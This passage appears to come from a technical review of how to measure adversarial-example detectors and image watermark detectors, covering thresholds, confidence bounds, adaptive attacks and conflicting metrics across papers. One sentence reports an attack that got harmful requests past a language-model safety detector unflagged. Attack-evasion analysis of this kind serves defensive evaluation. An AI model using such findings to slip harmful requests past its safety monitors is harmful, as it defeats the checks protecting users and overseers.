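With 256 bits and $\rho = 0.01$, a correlation that would be hard to notice in a small test, the standard deviation grows from 8 to about 15. If the counts still follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, about 11% of unmarked images reach 147 matches. The false-positive rate grows by a larger factor at strict thresholds. A rule that should produce one false positive in a million would produce about six in a thousand.

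Bits that always agree in groups of four have a similar effect. There are only 64 independent groups, so 13% of unmarked images would pass the threshold of 147. Any watermark in which one damaged value can flip several bits can have this problem, including Sun and Yang's. The earlier estimate that their detector would reject about 1.5% of images after two rounds of recompression also assumed independent bits, so it is only illustrative and can't serve as a guarantee.

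Drawing the secret bits at random only partly solves the problem. Even if the bits read from a photograph follow a pattern, their matches with freshly drawn random bits are independent. But the resulting false-positive rate is an average over all possible keys. An owner who uses one key for every picture needs the rate for that key, which may be higher if the key happens to agree with a pattern common to many photographs.

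Lee and Cho's measurements suggest that the false positive rate can depend on the key. They tested two watermarks, T2SMark and TAG-WM, with 100 keys each on 600 unmarked images, using thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of 1%. The rates for single keys ranged from 0% to 2.83%. Much of that range is chance, since a key with a true rate of 1% would produce about six false positives, give or take two or three. They found no clear evidence of differences beyond chance for T2SMark, but some evidence for TAG-WM in four of the eight conditions they tested, including after JPEG compression. An average over keys may therefore understate the rate for some owners' keys.

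### Thresholds set on clean images

Measuring the false-positive rate avoids the assumptions about bits. The tester scores a set of clean images and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them trigger a false alarm. Clean images are unmarked ones for a provenance detector and watermarked, unattacked ones for Sun and Yang's detector. However, the false-positive rate on new images is often higher than 1%.

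For seven of their eight watermarks, Lee and Cho set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of 100 unmarked images. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 new images. The rates below are averages over eight conditions: the original images and the images after each of seven distortions.

| Watermark | Target | Rate on 500 new images |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 1% | 1.7% |
| ZoDiac | 1% | 2.0% |
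| HSTR | 1% | 2.7% |
| HSQR | 1% | 2.8% |
| PRC | 1% | 3.4% |
| T2SMark | 1% | 1.0% |
| TAG-WM | 1% | 0.8% |

Lee and Cho point out that with 100 images the threshold depends on the most extreme scores. A short calculation shows that the first five rates should indeed be near 2%. Their rule for the 99th percentile places the threshold almost exactly at the second-highest of the 100 scores. Only one of the 100 images is above it, which looks like a rate of 1%. But a new image of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold if it takes either of the top two. Its chance of a false alarm is

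$$\frac{2}{101} \approx 2.0\%.$$

The average for the five watermarks was somewhat higher, at about 2.5%, but chance has a large effect with so few images. If many testers each set a threshold this way, nine in ten would get a true rate between about 0.4% and 4.7%. T2SMark and TAG-WM came closer to the target, probably because Lee and Cho scored each image with 100 keys, which gave them 10,000 scores for setting a threshold.

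Cross-checking with larger sets, where each threshold was set on 500 images and tested on 100 others, produced the rates of 0.8% to 1.2% mentioned earlier. Lee and Cho note that these rates describe the procedure, not the thresholds they had used in the benchmark. Correcting a threshold can also reduce detections. When they reset the thresholds on all 600 images, HSTR's detection rate for marked images after one kind of AI editing fell from 94% to 90%, averaged over the eight conditions.

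The benchmark's false positive tests cover unmarked images after ordinary distortions such as blur and compression. They don't cover unmarked images edited with AI, although the benchmark is about AI editing. An owner who expects many such images would need to test them separately.

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) had already raised the problem in *PASA*, which describes a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's scores and the map of influential pixels change. They set thresholds for false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on held-out benign samples, but considered it "highly unlikely" that the same rates would hold on the test set. They therefore plotted the test rate against the target rate for their own detector and four others. Theirs did better than the others on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but another detector had the lowest rates on CIFAR-100.

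The mismatch can also distort detection rates. MagNet, one of the other detectors, caught 28.6% of CW attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier at a nominal false positive rate of 5%, and 90.4% at 10%. When detection rises this steeply with the false positive rate, a threshold that exceeds its planned rate by a few percentage points can about triple the measured detection rate.

A false-positive guarantee for a detector with two tests also has to state how the detector combines them. Bhusal and colleagues say in one passage that the detector rejects a sample if either test fails, and in another that it accepts a sample if either test passes. If each test alone had a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate would be between 1% and 2% under the first rule and at most 1% under the second.

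### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the distribution

The ranking argument that explains Lee and Cho's rates can also produce a guarantee. Suppose the tester scores $n$ clean images, with higher scores more suspicious, and puts the threshold at the $k$-th highest score. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, so that every order of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely, then

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \leq \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

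To keep the false-positive probability at or below a target $\alpha$, the tester sets the threshold at the $k$-th highest score among $n$ clean images, where $k$ is the largest whole number that doesn't exceed $\alpha(n+1)$. This approach, called conformal prediction, needs no model of the bits and no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. For a target of 1% with 100 images, $k$ is 1, so the threshold has to be the highest score.

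The bound is an average over all the sets of clean images the tester might have drawn. Some sets give a threshold that is too lenient, and the owner is stuck with the one actually drawn. With 100 images and the threshold at the highest score, there is still a 37% chance that the true rate is above 1%. A tester who wants to be 95% sure has to use a stricter rank:

| Clean images | Rank for a 1% rate on average | Rank for a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence |
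|---|---|---|
| 100 | highest | not possible |
| 300 | 3rd highest | highest |
| 500 | 5th highest | 2nd highest |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 5th highest |

For Sun and Yang's detector, the score would be the BER. An owner who permits one round of recompression could watermark 1,000 pictures, recompress them, sort them by BER and use the fifth-highest value as the bit-error threshold. The detector would then reject at most 1% of such pictures, with 95% confidence. If that value were 0.02, the published threshold of 0.01 would be too strict for this processing, and the owner would have to accept either more false alarms or more missed attacks.

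The guarantee fails if the new pictures differ from the ones the tester scored, as they would if a software update added a second round of compression. It also doesn't apply to each type of picture separately. If a tenth of the pictures are night photographs, a detector with an overall false-positive rate of 1% could reject 10% of the night photographs and none of the others. There is no similar guarantee for missed attacks, because attackers can choose images unlike those in the test set.

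### How much a count of errors can support

When the threshold is already fixed, the tester only has to count how many clean images the detector rejects. A count of zero doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

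If a detector flags none of 1,000 clean images, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of images. If the detector flags some of the images, the limit can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Images rejected | Upper limit if 1,000 tested | If 3,000 tested | If 50,000 tested |
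|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.10% | 0.006% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.16% | 0.009% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 0.26% | 0.016% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.56% | 0.034% |

It takes many clean images to show that a false positive rate is low. In the earlier example with one attack per 1,000 images, the rate had to be about 0.085% for half of the rejected images to be attacks. Establishing that would take about 3,500 clean images with no rejections. Sun and Yang had enough images, since they watermarked all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set to measure classification accuracy. Recompressing these once and running the detector on them would have given a much tighter limit on the false positive rate than the 1,000 pictures used for the attacks.

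The same method applies to the effective false negative rate (EFNR). For a rate above zero, it is usual to give a limit on each side. The exact 95% interval for $x$ errors in $n$ images runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$P(X \geq x \mid p_L) = 0.025 \quad \text{and} \quad P(X \leq x \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

Sun and Yang's EFNR of 5.8% for the type 1 CW attack at a threshold of 0.0025 is 58 images out of 1,000. The exact interval is 4.4% to 7.4%. Wilson's method, a common approximation, gives 4.5% to 7.4%.

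The fall in the EFNR from 25.3% at a threshold of 0.01 also has an interval. Lowering the threshold can only remove images from the accepted set, so the fall is a count of the additional harmful images the detector stopped. It stopped 195 more out of 1,000, which gives an interval of about 17 to 22 percentage points. The uncertainty is too small for chance to explain the improvement, but an owner comparing costs should try both ends of the range.

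These intervals account only for the sampling error from using 1,000 ImageNet pictures that ResNet50V2 labels correctly before and after watermarking. The EFNR interval also applies only to one attack with fixed settings, so an attacker who prepares for the stricter threshold could push the EFNR above 7.4%.

The images also have to be independent. Suppose a fixed camera takes 10,000 frames of 20 different scenes and the detector rejects none. Treating the frames as independent gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the false-positive rate. If frames of the same scene always pass or fail together, there are only 20 independent observations, and the limit is 14%. Lee and Cho note that 600 images scored with 100 keys don't amount to 60,000 independent images. They also give no binomial interval for their averages over several watermarks and distortions, because those averages don't come from a single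 count of independent trials.

### What a guarantee should state

The guarantees above cover only images that nobody has deliberately altered, but an attacker may want to cause false alarms. In Rusert's tests on text, the RedHerring attack lowered detector accuracy by 20 to 71 percentage points on average, depending on the detector and the dataset. An owner should therefore treat a sudden rise in rejections as a possible attack, even if the classifier would have labelled every rejected image correctly.

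A statement based on Sun and Yang's proof needs no confidence level, but it has to name its conditions:

The encoder watermarked a JPEG file whose step sizes at the 16 candidate positions are no larger than those of quality factor 50. If the detector receives that file unchanged and has the right key, it finds no wrong bits and accepts the file at every threshold. This result is proved, but the proof does not cover recompressed files or images without a watermark.

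A statement about recompressed images has to rest on measurement. With invented figures, it might read:

> We photographed 3,000 different items with our factory cameras in March 2026, watermarked each photograph when we took it, and re-saved it once as a JPEG at a random quality factor from 50 to 99. At a bit-error threshold of 0.01, chosen on other photographs, the detector rejected 3 of the 3,000. With 95% confidence, it rejects fewer than 0.26% of photographs that we take and process this way. This measured rate does not cover photographs that have no watermark, have been resized, cropped or recompressed again, or have been altered to cause a false alarm.

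## Testing against attackers who know the detector

Every DR and EFNR is measured against one named attack. Sun and Yang's EFNR ranges from 0% to 25.3% at the same threshold, depending only on the attack. A real attacker will look for the attack that works best, so an owner needs to know the highest EFNR that any attack can reach within a stated limit.

### The worst attack within a limit

The limit should cover what the attacker knows, how much the attacker may alter an image, and how many attempts are allowed. Within it, an attacker can use a different attack for each image. Let $F_i(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ gets image $i$ past the detector and changes the output, and 0 otherwise. Then

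$$\max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_i F_i(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_a F_i(a).$$

The left side is the EFNR of the best single attack. The right side is the fraction of images on which at least one attack succeeds, and is the safer figure to report.

At a threshold of 0.01, the most successful single attack on Sun and Yang's detector is type 1 CW, with 253 successes. The other attacks succeeded 70 times in total. If all the attacks started from the same 1,000 pictures, the worst-case EFNR over the published attacks is between 25.3% and 32.3%, depending on how many pictures were successfully attacked in more than one way.

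The published results don't give a worst-case EFNR for a fixed limit on pixel changes. The highest EFNR for attacks run with a cap of $\epsilon = 8$ is 1.5%, but CW has no such cap. If CW changed no pixel by more than 8 levels in most of its 253 successful images, the EFNR at $\epsilon = 8$ would be closer to 25%. Sun and Yang could check this by measuring the pixel changes in the files they already have.

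### The ten detectors of 2017

Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* shows how much a detection rate can depend on what the attacker knows. They tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. One didn't know about the detector, one knew everything about it, and one knew how the defender had trained it but had no access to the trained version.

The table shows four of the ten. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and JSMA is another early attack.

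| What the detector examines | Earlier, weaker attacks | CW, attacker unaware of the detector | CW, attacker knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image, using a second network (two detectors) | nearly 100% of FGSM and JSMA detected on MNIST | about 98% detected on MNIST; 70% on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 40% | every attack succeeded on MNIST, with similar results on CIFAR-10 |
| The classifier's inner layers, using a second network | 99% of FGSM and JSMA detected on CIFAR-10 | 81% detected at an FPR of 28% | the attack defeated the detector completely |
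| How much the classifier's answers vary when parts of it are switched off at random | 96% of FGSM and JSMA detected on MNIST at an FPR below 1% | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeeded |

The detector in the last row resisted attack best. The first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They worked out why the attack's search was failing, changed what it was searching for, and succeeded 98% of the time. A failed attack may only show that the attack was badly designed. Here, a researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have published a DR of 60% against an attacker who knew the detector.

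Another detector worked by picking up the slight changes that ordinary attacks make to the borders of MNIST digits, which are almost always black. Carlini and Wagner found no such effect on CIFAR-10, so they recommend testing on more than MNIST. They also recommend using strong attacks, showing that attacks fail even when the attacker knows the detector, reporting the DR at an FPR of 1%, and releasing the code, which was not done for seven of the ten detectors.

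Keeping the trained detector secret gave little protection. In one test, an attacker trained a substitute detector on separate data, and 98% of the attacks designed for the substitute also worked on the real detector. A watermark key is a better secret, because it is random and training a substitute wouldn't reveal it.

Later defences did little better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and then all thirteen in a group published between 2018 and 2020. The seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they hid the information an attack uses to improve an image but did not remove the weakness itself.

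### Recent detectors under direct attack

As of 2026, detectors still mostly fail when attackers target them directly. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four standard detectors on three image collections, using attacks designed for each detector. At an FPR of 5%, the detectors caught between 0% and 2.4% of the attacked images. In every case, attacked images scored as less suspicious than clean ones more than half the time.

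Their own detector is a second classifier, trained on attacks aimed at itself, that checks how strongly it supports the first classifier's answer. When they attacked it in the same way, it caught 39% to 47% of the attacks. Without training against such attacks, the share of successful attacks that got past the detector on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%.

These attacks limited the change to each pixel. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far limited the overall change instead ($p = 2$), the DR was 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN, a set of house-number images, but 62% on STL-10. Image size probably explains part of the difference. Their overall limit was 3.0, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Changing every value in a 32×32 image by 8 levels out of 255 gives an overall change of 1.7, so the limit allowed a larger attack than this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The same change gives 5.2 in a 96×96 image,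 the original size of STL-10 images, so the limit was tighter there.

If both kinds of alteration are allowed, the detector's DR on CIFAR-10 is at most 2.7%. The 39% applies only to attackers who keep to the per-pixel limit. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report both results and describe the weakness in their abstract. They also checked that every attacked image they scored stayed within its limit and fooled the classifier. This excludes attacks that failed to fool the classifier, but a weak attempt to evade the detector could still have inflated the detection rates.

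*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports a similar failure outside images. An attack that wasn't aimed at the detector still succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests to one language model and 94% to another, without the detector flagging any.

### Why a strong detector implies a strong classifier

Researchers can't try every attack, but they can check whether a claimed result is plausible. Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$.

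Treat the detector and its classifier as one system $f$ that returns either a label or a rejection. Call $f$ safe on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either rejects it or gives the right label. Now build a classifier $g$ that handles a received image $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If $f$ returns a label, return that label.
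2. If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, search for any image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that $f$ accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose $f$ is safe on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. If $f$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $f$ rejects it, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $f$ accepts $x$. Whatever image $x'$ it finds satisfies

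$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so $f$ gives $x'$ the right label too. The new classifier is therefore correct on every alteration of $x$ up to $\epsilon/2$. Error-correcting codes work in the same way: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 could take impossibly long, so nobody would use $g$ in practice. Tramèr argues that the existence of $g$ would still be surprising, because $g$ needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence suggests that lack of data holds robust classifiers back more than lack of computing power. He doesn't prove this, so someone who believes that a slow search could make classifiers much more robust can accept the theorem and still believe the detector's results.

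### Using the argument to check an EFNR

The system $f$ can fail on an image in three ways. It can mislabel the original, reject the original, or accept an altered version and mislabel it. This gives

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \geq 1 - (\text{clean error} + \text{FPR} + \text{EFNR}),$$

where the EFNR is the worst case at distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr uses the ordinary false negative rate in this formula, but the EFNR fits his definition more closely because an accepted image with the right label does no harm.

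Readers can check a published EFNR by calculating the right side and comparing it with the accuracy of the best known robust classifier at $\epsilon/2$, for the same data and distance measure. Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector has a clean error of 7%, an FPR of 5% and an EFNR of 1% for changes of up to 8 levels. These figures imply a classifier that is right on at least 87% of images after changes of up to 4 levels. The best such classifier that Tramèr cites, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. An EFNR below about 9% would therefore have implied a new record in classification, and a weak attack would have been the more likely explanation. A check made now should use the current record.

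Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied the existence of classifiers more robust than any then known. One detector had a clean error of 5%, a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 19%, which implies a classifier with an accuracy of at least 56% at half the attack size, compared with 10% for the best known classifier.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector passed, with an implied accuracy of 66%, below the record of 79%, but other researchers broke it. The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the inequality above. The usual measure of patch size, which counts neighbouring altered pixels, doesn't qualify, so the check can't be used for the patch attacks discussed earlier.

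### Does the check work for a watermark?

Sun and Yang's detector appears to fail the check. ResNet50V2 has a clean error of 33.5% on watermarked images, the FPR on untouched ones is zero, and the highest EFNR among the attacks run at $\epsilon = 8$ is 1.5%. Together, these rates imply an accuracy of 65% at $\epsilon = 4$. By comparison, Tramèr lists robust ImageNet classifiers with accuracies of 55% for perturbations of one level and 30% for perturbations of five levels.

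Tramèr doesn't discuss watermarks, so what follows extends his argument and is not a published result. The comparison fails in two places.

The proof requires the system to be safe on every altered image within $\epsilon$, including images that only someone with the secret key could find. Sun and Yang's EFNR counts only images that attackers found without the key. The implied classifier searches with the key and might find a mislabeled image with an intact watermark that no attacker would have found. A low EFNR therefore doesn't guarantee that the implied classifier is robust.

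Even a robust classifier of this kind wouldn't be a breakthrough, because it would only work on images watermarked with its own key. Such a classifier is easy to build. Before anyone can attack a picture, the encoder could classify it and hide the label in the watermark. ImageNet's 1,000 labels need 10 bits, so a 480×360 image has room for 1,080 copies of its label. The receiver could read the label from these copies without classifying the picture, and would get it right even if an attack had damaged many of them. Robustness records for unmarked images therefore can't show that a watermark detector's EFNR is implausibly low.

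There is more reason to doubt the type 2 results. Rejection played no part in them, so they imply that an ordinary pretrained classifier, helped only by the detector's rounding, kept its original label for at least 98.5% of the attacked images. Either the changes this attacker can make are harmless, or the attack failed to find the harmful ones.

### Planting a success for the attack to find

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that can help tell these apart. The test modifies a defence so that a successful attack is guaranteed to exist, then runs the original attack to see whether it succeeds.

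For each test image, the researchers generate some copies with alterations well inside the size limit and others with alterations right at the limit. They then retrain only the classifier's last layer to give the two groups different labels, so every copy at the limit is a successful attack on the original image. The test score is the share of images for which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs at least 95% to pass. The researchers also try random alterations, because the test is too easy if random guessing can pass it.

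When a defense includes a detector, the planted images must also get past it. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version of the test if the detector rarely rejects anything, so Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted version in which the attack must find an image that the detector rejects. An adequate attack passes both versions.

The test covered 13 published defences, including three detectors, and the original attacks failed it for 11 of them. The original attack on one detector was not designed to evade it, and scored 26% on the regular version of the test and 63% on the inverted version. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99%, and cut the share of images on which the defence held from a reported 99% to below 12%.

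An attack can pass the test and still be used wrongly. In one of the two flawed evaluations that passed, the attack used the classifier's own answers instead of the true labels, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test couldn't detect this because its modified classifier makes no mistakes on the original images. Some attacks failed the test but still broke the defence, so a low score means the evaluation can't be trusted, whether or not the defence is weak.

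The test would need a small change for Sun and Yang's detector. If the planted images passed only because someone had used the key to make them, an attacker without the key could fail to find them even if the attack was sound. The tester should instead plant images that match the watermarked original in the last three digits at all 16 candidate positions, since the type 2 attacker can produce those without a key. If the type 2 attack then missed most of the planted images, the EFNRs of 0% to 1.5% under that attack would be weak evidence that the detector is safe.

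### What Sun and Yang's attackers leave untested

Sun and Yang tested attackers who know the method, which many earlier detector papers did not do. They describe an adaptive attacker as someone who could use perfect knowledge to generate the strongest adversarial examples. Their two adaptive attackers fall short of this because each deals with only part of the defence.

The type 1 attacker plans for JPEG compression but doesn't try to protect the watermark. The type 2 attacker protects the watermark only after computing the attack, and doesn't then look for another alteration to replace what the repair undid. Neither deliberately uses the wrong bits that the threshold allows. The type 1 CW attacker got 616 of 1,000 images under the threshold without aiming for it. An attack that searched for a wrong label and an acceptable BER at the same time could well beat the published 25.3%.

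Such an attack would need careful design, because the detector's rounding hides information as obfuscated gradients do. A small change to a coefficient usually leaves the rounded integer the same, so it doesn't show which direction the search should take. A first attempt could fail for this reason alone, which makes the planted-success test particularly useful here.

Sun and Yang also mention attackers who learn by sending repeated queries but don't test any. Repetition helps even an attacker who learns nothing from the answers. At a threshold of 0.0025, the EFNR for type 1 CW is 5.8%, so someone who attacks ten pictures chosen at random has a

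$$1 - (1 - 0.058)^{10} \approx 45\%$$

chance of at least one success. At a threshold of 0.01 the chance is about 95%. An attacker who can see which images the detector accepts could do better still, because each answer gives some information about the secret positions.

The owner could limit the number of attempts or watch for series of similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that watches for such series. An attack designed to evade this type of detector succeeded against it, but only by adding a substantial amount of noise, according to the researchers. Nobody appears to have tested such a detector together with a watermark.

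The tests also don't cover an owner who uses one key for many images. Each block uses 18 secret bits, so a 480×360 image uses 48,600. Sun and Yang assume that attackers don't have these bits, but don't state whether each image gets new ones. If a camera reuses them, the carriers are in the same places in every picture, and the encoder leaves each carrier close to a multiple of its quality-50 step. An attacker who collected enough pictures might be able to work out the positions from this regularity.

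An attacker who knew the positions could freely alter 11 of the 16 candidate coefficients in each block, whereas the type 2 attacker has to protect all 16. An attacker who also recovered the watermark bits and the switch bits could write a valid watermark into any altered image. To measure the risk, a tester could give the attacker 10, 100 and 1,000 pictures watermarked with the same key and report the EFNR for each number. If the EFNR rises with the number of pictures, the owner needs to change the key before an attacker can collect enough pictures to raise it.

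## Comparing figures from different papers

Other researchers also count the attacks that get past a detector and do harm, but they call the result an undetected rate, an error rate or an attack success rate. Some compare the classifier's answer with the picture's true label, and others check whether the attacker got the label they wanted. They also divide by different totals. Zhu and colleagues use "detection rate" for a different figure, and ranking two detectors by it can give the opposite order to ranking them by the DR.

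### The undetected rate

Qin, Frosst and colleagues proposed the undetected rate in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), two years before Sun and Yang's paper. Earlier work had reported only the share of adversarial examples that a detector caught. Qin and colleagues thought this was not enough because a detector doesn't need to catch an attack that fails.

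Their detector uses a capsule network, a classifier that produces a group of numbers for each class describing how an object of that class appears in the picture. A second network redraws the picture from the numbers for the predicted class. If an attack makes the classifier label a picture of an 8 as a 3, the redrawn picture usually looks unlike the input. The detector measures the distance $d(x)$ between the input and the redrawn picture, and rejects the input if $d(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$.

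Let $f(x_i')$ be the classifier's label for attacked image $i$, $y_i$ the true label and $t_i$ the label the attacker wants. The undetected rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are

$$R_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i') = t_i \text{ and } d(x_i') \leq \theta\},$$

$$R_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i') \neq y_i \text{ and } d(x_i') \leq \theta\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Without the condition on $d$, the same formulas give the attack's success rates, $S_t$ and $S_u$.

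The untargeted rate $R_u$ is almost the same as the EFNR. Both divide by all attacked images, but $R_u$ compares the new label with the true one, while the EFNR compares it with the label the classifier gave before the attack. The two agree on every image that the classifier originally got right. They can differ if the classifier had already mistaken a cat for a dog. If the detector accepts the attacked image, the image counts toward $R_u$ but not the EFNR when the label is still "dog", and toward the EFNR but not $R_u$ when the attack has changed the label to "cat".

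Sun and Yang tested only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, so their EFNR equals $R_u$. The two measures could have differed greatly if the pictures had not been selected. ResNet50V2 mislabels 33.5% of watermarked ImageNet pictures and the detector accepts them all, so $R_u$ would be 33.5% without an attack. The effect is small for Qin and colleagues, whose capsule network mislabels 0.6% of ordinary MNIST digits. Their detector accepts a third of those, so the undetected rate is 0.2% without an attack.

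The targeted rate $R_t$ counts only accepted images with the label the attacker wanted. Comparing Sun and Yang's EFNR with a published $R_t$ would therefore hold their detector to a stricter standard.

### What the success rate adds

Qin and colleagues report the success rate next to each undetected rate, so readers can see how much of the protection comes from the detector. The table shows MNIST results for an attack they designed to evade the detector. The attack alternates between pushing the classifier towards a wrong label and bringing the redrawn picture closer to the input. "Ordinary network" means a conventional classifier adapted to redraw pictures in the same way.

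| Attack | Network | Success rate | Undetected rate | Share of successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | capsule | 50.7% | 33.7% | 66% |
| Targeted | ordinary | 98.6% | 68.1% | 69% |
| Untargeted | capsule | 88.1% | 37.9% | 43% |
| Untargeted | ordinary | 99.4% | 87.7% | 88% |

Against the targeted attack, the capsule network has half the undetected rate of the ordinary network. Nearly all of this difference is because the capsule network's classifier is harder to fool, since the two detectors miss similar shares of the successful attacks. Against the untargeted attack, the classifiers are closer in how hard they are to fool, and the capsule network's detector does much better. The undetected rate alone is not enough to tell whether a difference comes from the classifier or the detector.

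Standard targeted PGD fooled the capsule network 86% of the time, but the detector caught nearly every successful image. The evasive version fooled the network only 50.7% of the time, but the detector missed two thirds of its successful images.

The undetected rate counts some images as failures even though they aren't deceptive. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Qin, Frosst and colleagues asked people to label images that had fooled an improved version of the system. People often chose the attacker's label too, because the attack had changed the digit or object until it resembled the target. The researchers call such attacks "deflected" and argue that they are no longer adversarial.

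Whether an undetected change from a 3 to a convincing 8 should count as a miss depends on the detector's job. A classifier that reads the altered image as an 8 has made no mistake. But Sun and Yang's detector is supposed to notice that someone has altered the picture since the encoder marked it, so the change is a miss even if everyone would read the result as an 8.

### Bit codes for classes

Zhu and colleagues' pseudorandom classifier also uses a bit threshold to reject inputs, but its bits come from the classifier's answer instead of the image. Each class gets a random code with two bits set to 1. The codes have 5 bits for the three ten-class datasets, which allows exactly ten codes, and 50 bits for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

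The network learns to output the code. Each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that divides the classes into two random groups. A picture of a cat altered so that the network classifies it as a dog may keep some cat features, so the answers may form a code that belongs to no class. To keep attackers from controlling the answers, the system passes each pixel value through a hash function with a secret key before classification. For most of the datasets, the hash function turns one byte into 32 random-looking bytes.

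For each bit the network gives a number between 0 and 1. The system rounds numbers above 0.9 to 1, numbers below 0.1 to 0 and the rest to 0.5. It then adds up the differences from each class's code and finds the closest one:

$$D = \min_{c}\sum_{j}|b_j - \pi_j(c)|,$$

where $b_j$ is the rounded output for bit $j$ and $\pi_j(c)$ is that bit in the code for class $c$. The system accepts the closest class if $D \leq \tau$ and otherwise rejects the input. The threshold $\tau$ is 3 for CIFAR-100 and 0 for the other datasets. (One passage in the paper requires the distance to be less than $\tau$, but with $\tau = 0$ that would reject every input.)

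A threshold of three wrong bits out of 50 is 6%, while Sun and Yang's detector uses 1%, but the percentages aren't comparable because the effect of a threshold depends on how far apart the codes are. Two different CIFAR-100 codes with two 1s each differ in only two or four places. An output of 50 zeros is two bits away from every code, so a single classifier would accept it even though it doesn't favor any class.

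Combining classifiers makes an input less likely to be accepted. If the output bits for a 10-class dataset were random, one classifier would accept 10 of the 32 possible outputs, or 31%. Zhu and colleagues mostly use three classifiers with separate codes and keys, and reject an input if any of them rejects it. With independent random outputs, all three would accept the same input about 3% of the time. The outputs for a real attack aren't random, so this calculation can't replace a test.

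### A detection rate with a different total

Zhu and colleagues report an error rate and a detection rate. Let $R$ be the number of attacked images that the system rejects, $W$ the number it accepts with a wrong label, and $N$ the total. If every alteration stays within the size limit, their formulas reduce to

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{W}{N}, \qquad \text{detection rate} = \frac{R}{R+W}.$$

The error rate is the same as Qin and colleagues' $R_u$. The detection rate differs from the DR, which is $R/N$. Zhu and colleagues describe it as the share of adversarial examples detected, but their formula counts "invalid" as an answer that differs from the true label. Every rejected image therefore counts in both the numerator and the denominator, including images whose label the attack would not have changed. The formula leaves out only images that the system accepts and labels correctly.

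Suppose a system rejects 180 of 1,000 attacked images, accepts 20 with a wrong label and labels the other 800 correctly. Its detection rate by this formula is 180/200, or 90%, while its DR is 18%. A reader who has both published rates can recover the DR:

$$\text{DR} = \text{error rate} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{1 - \text{detection rate}}.$$

A published detection rate of 100% means only that the system accepted no wrong labels and rejected at least one image, so it doesn't show how many images the system rejected. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign pictures, Zhu and colleagues report a detection rate of 100% for two attacks prepared on a substitute classifier. Each attack used 1,000 images, so the system could have rejected all of them, or rejected one and labelled the other 999 correctly.

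If the system accepts every attacked image and labels it correctly, both $R$ and $W$ are zero and the detection rate is undefined. This happened with PGD on MNIST. The attack changed about 90% of the scrambled bytes, which changed the classifier's output more than 99% of the time. But the attacker has to send an ordinary picture, and converting the scrambled bytes back to pixel values gave almost exactly the original. The error rate was zero, the best possible result, while the ordinary false negative rate was 100%. A poor conversion may partly explain this, so Zhu and colleagues also tried one that forced nearly all the pixel values to change, and they report that it improved the attacks only slightly.

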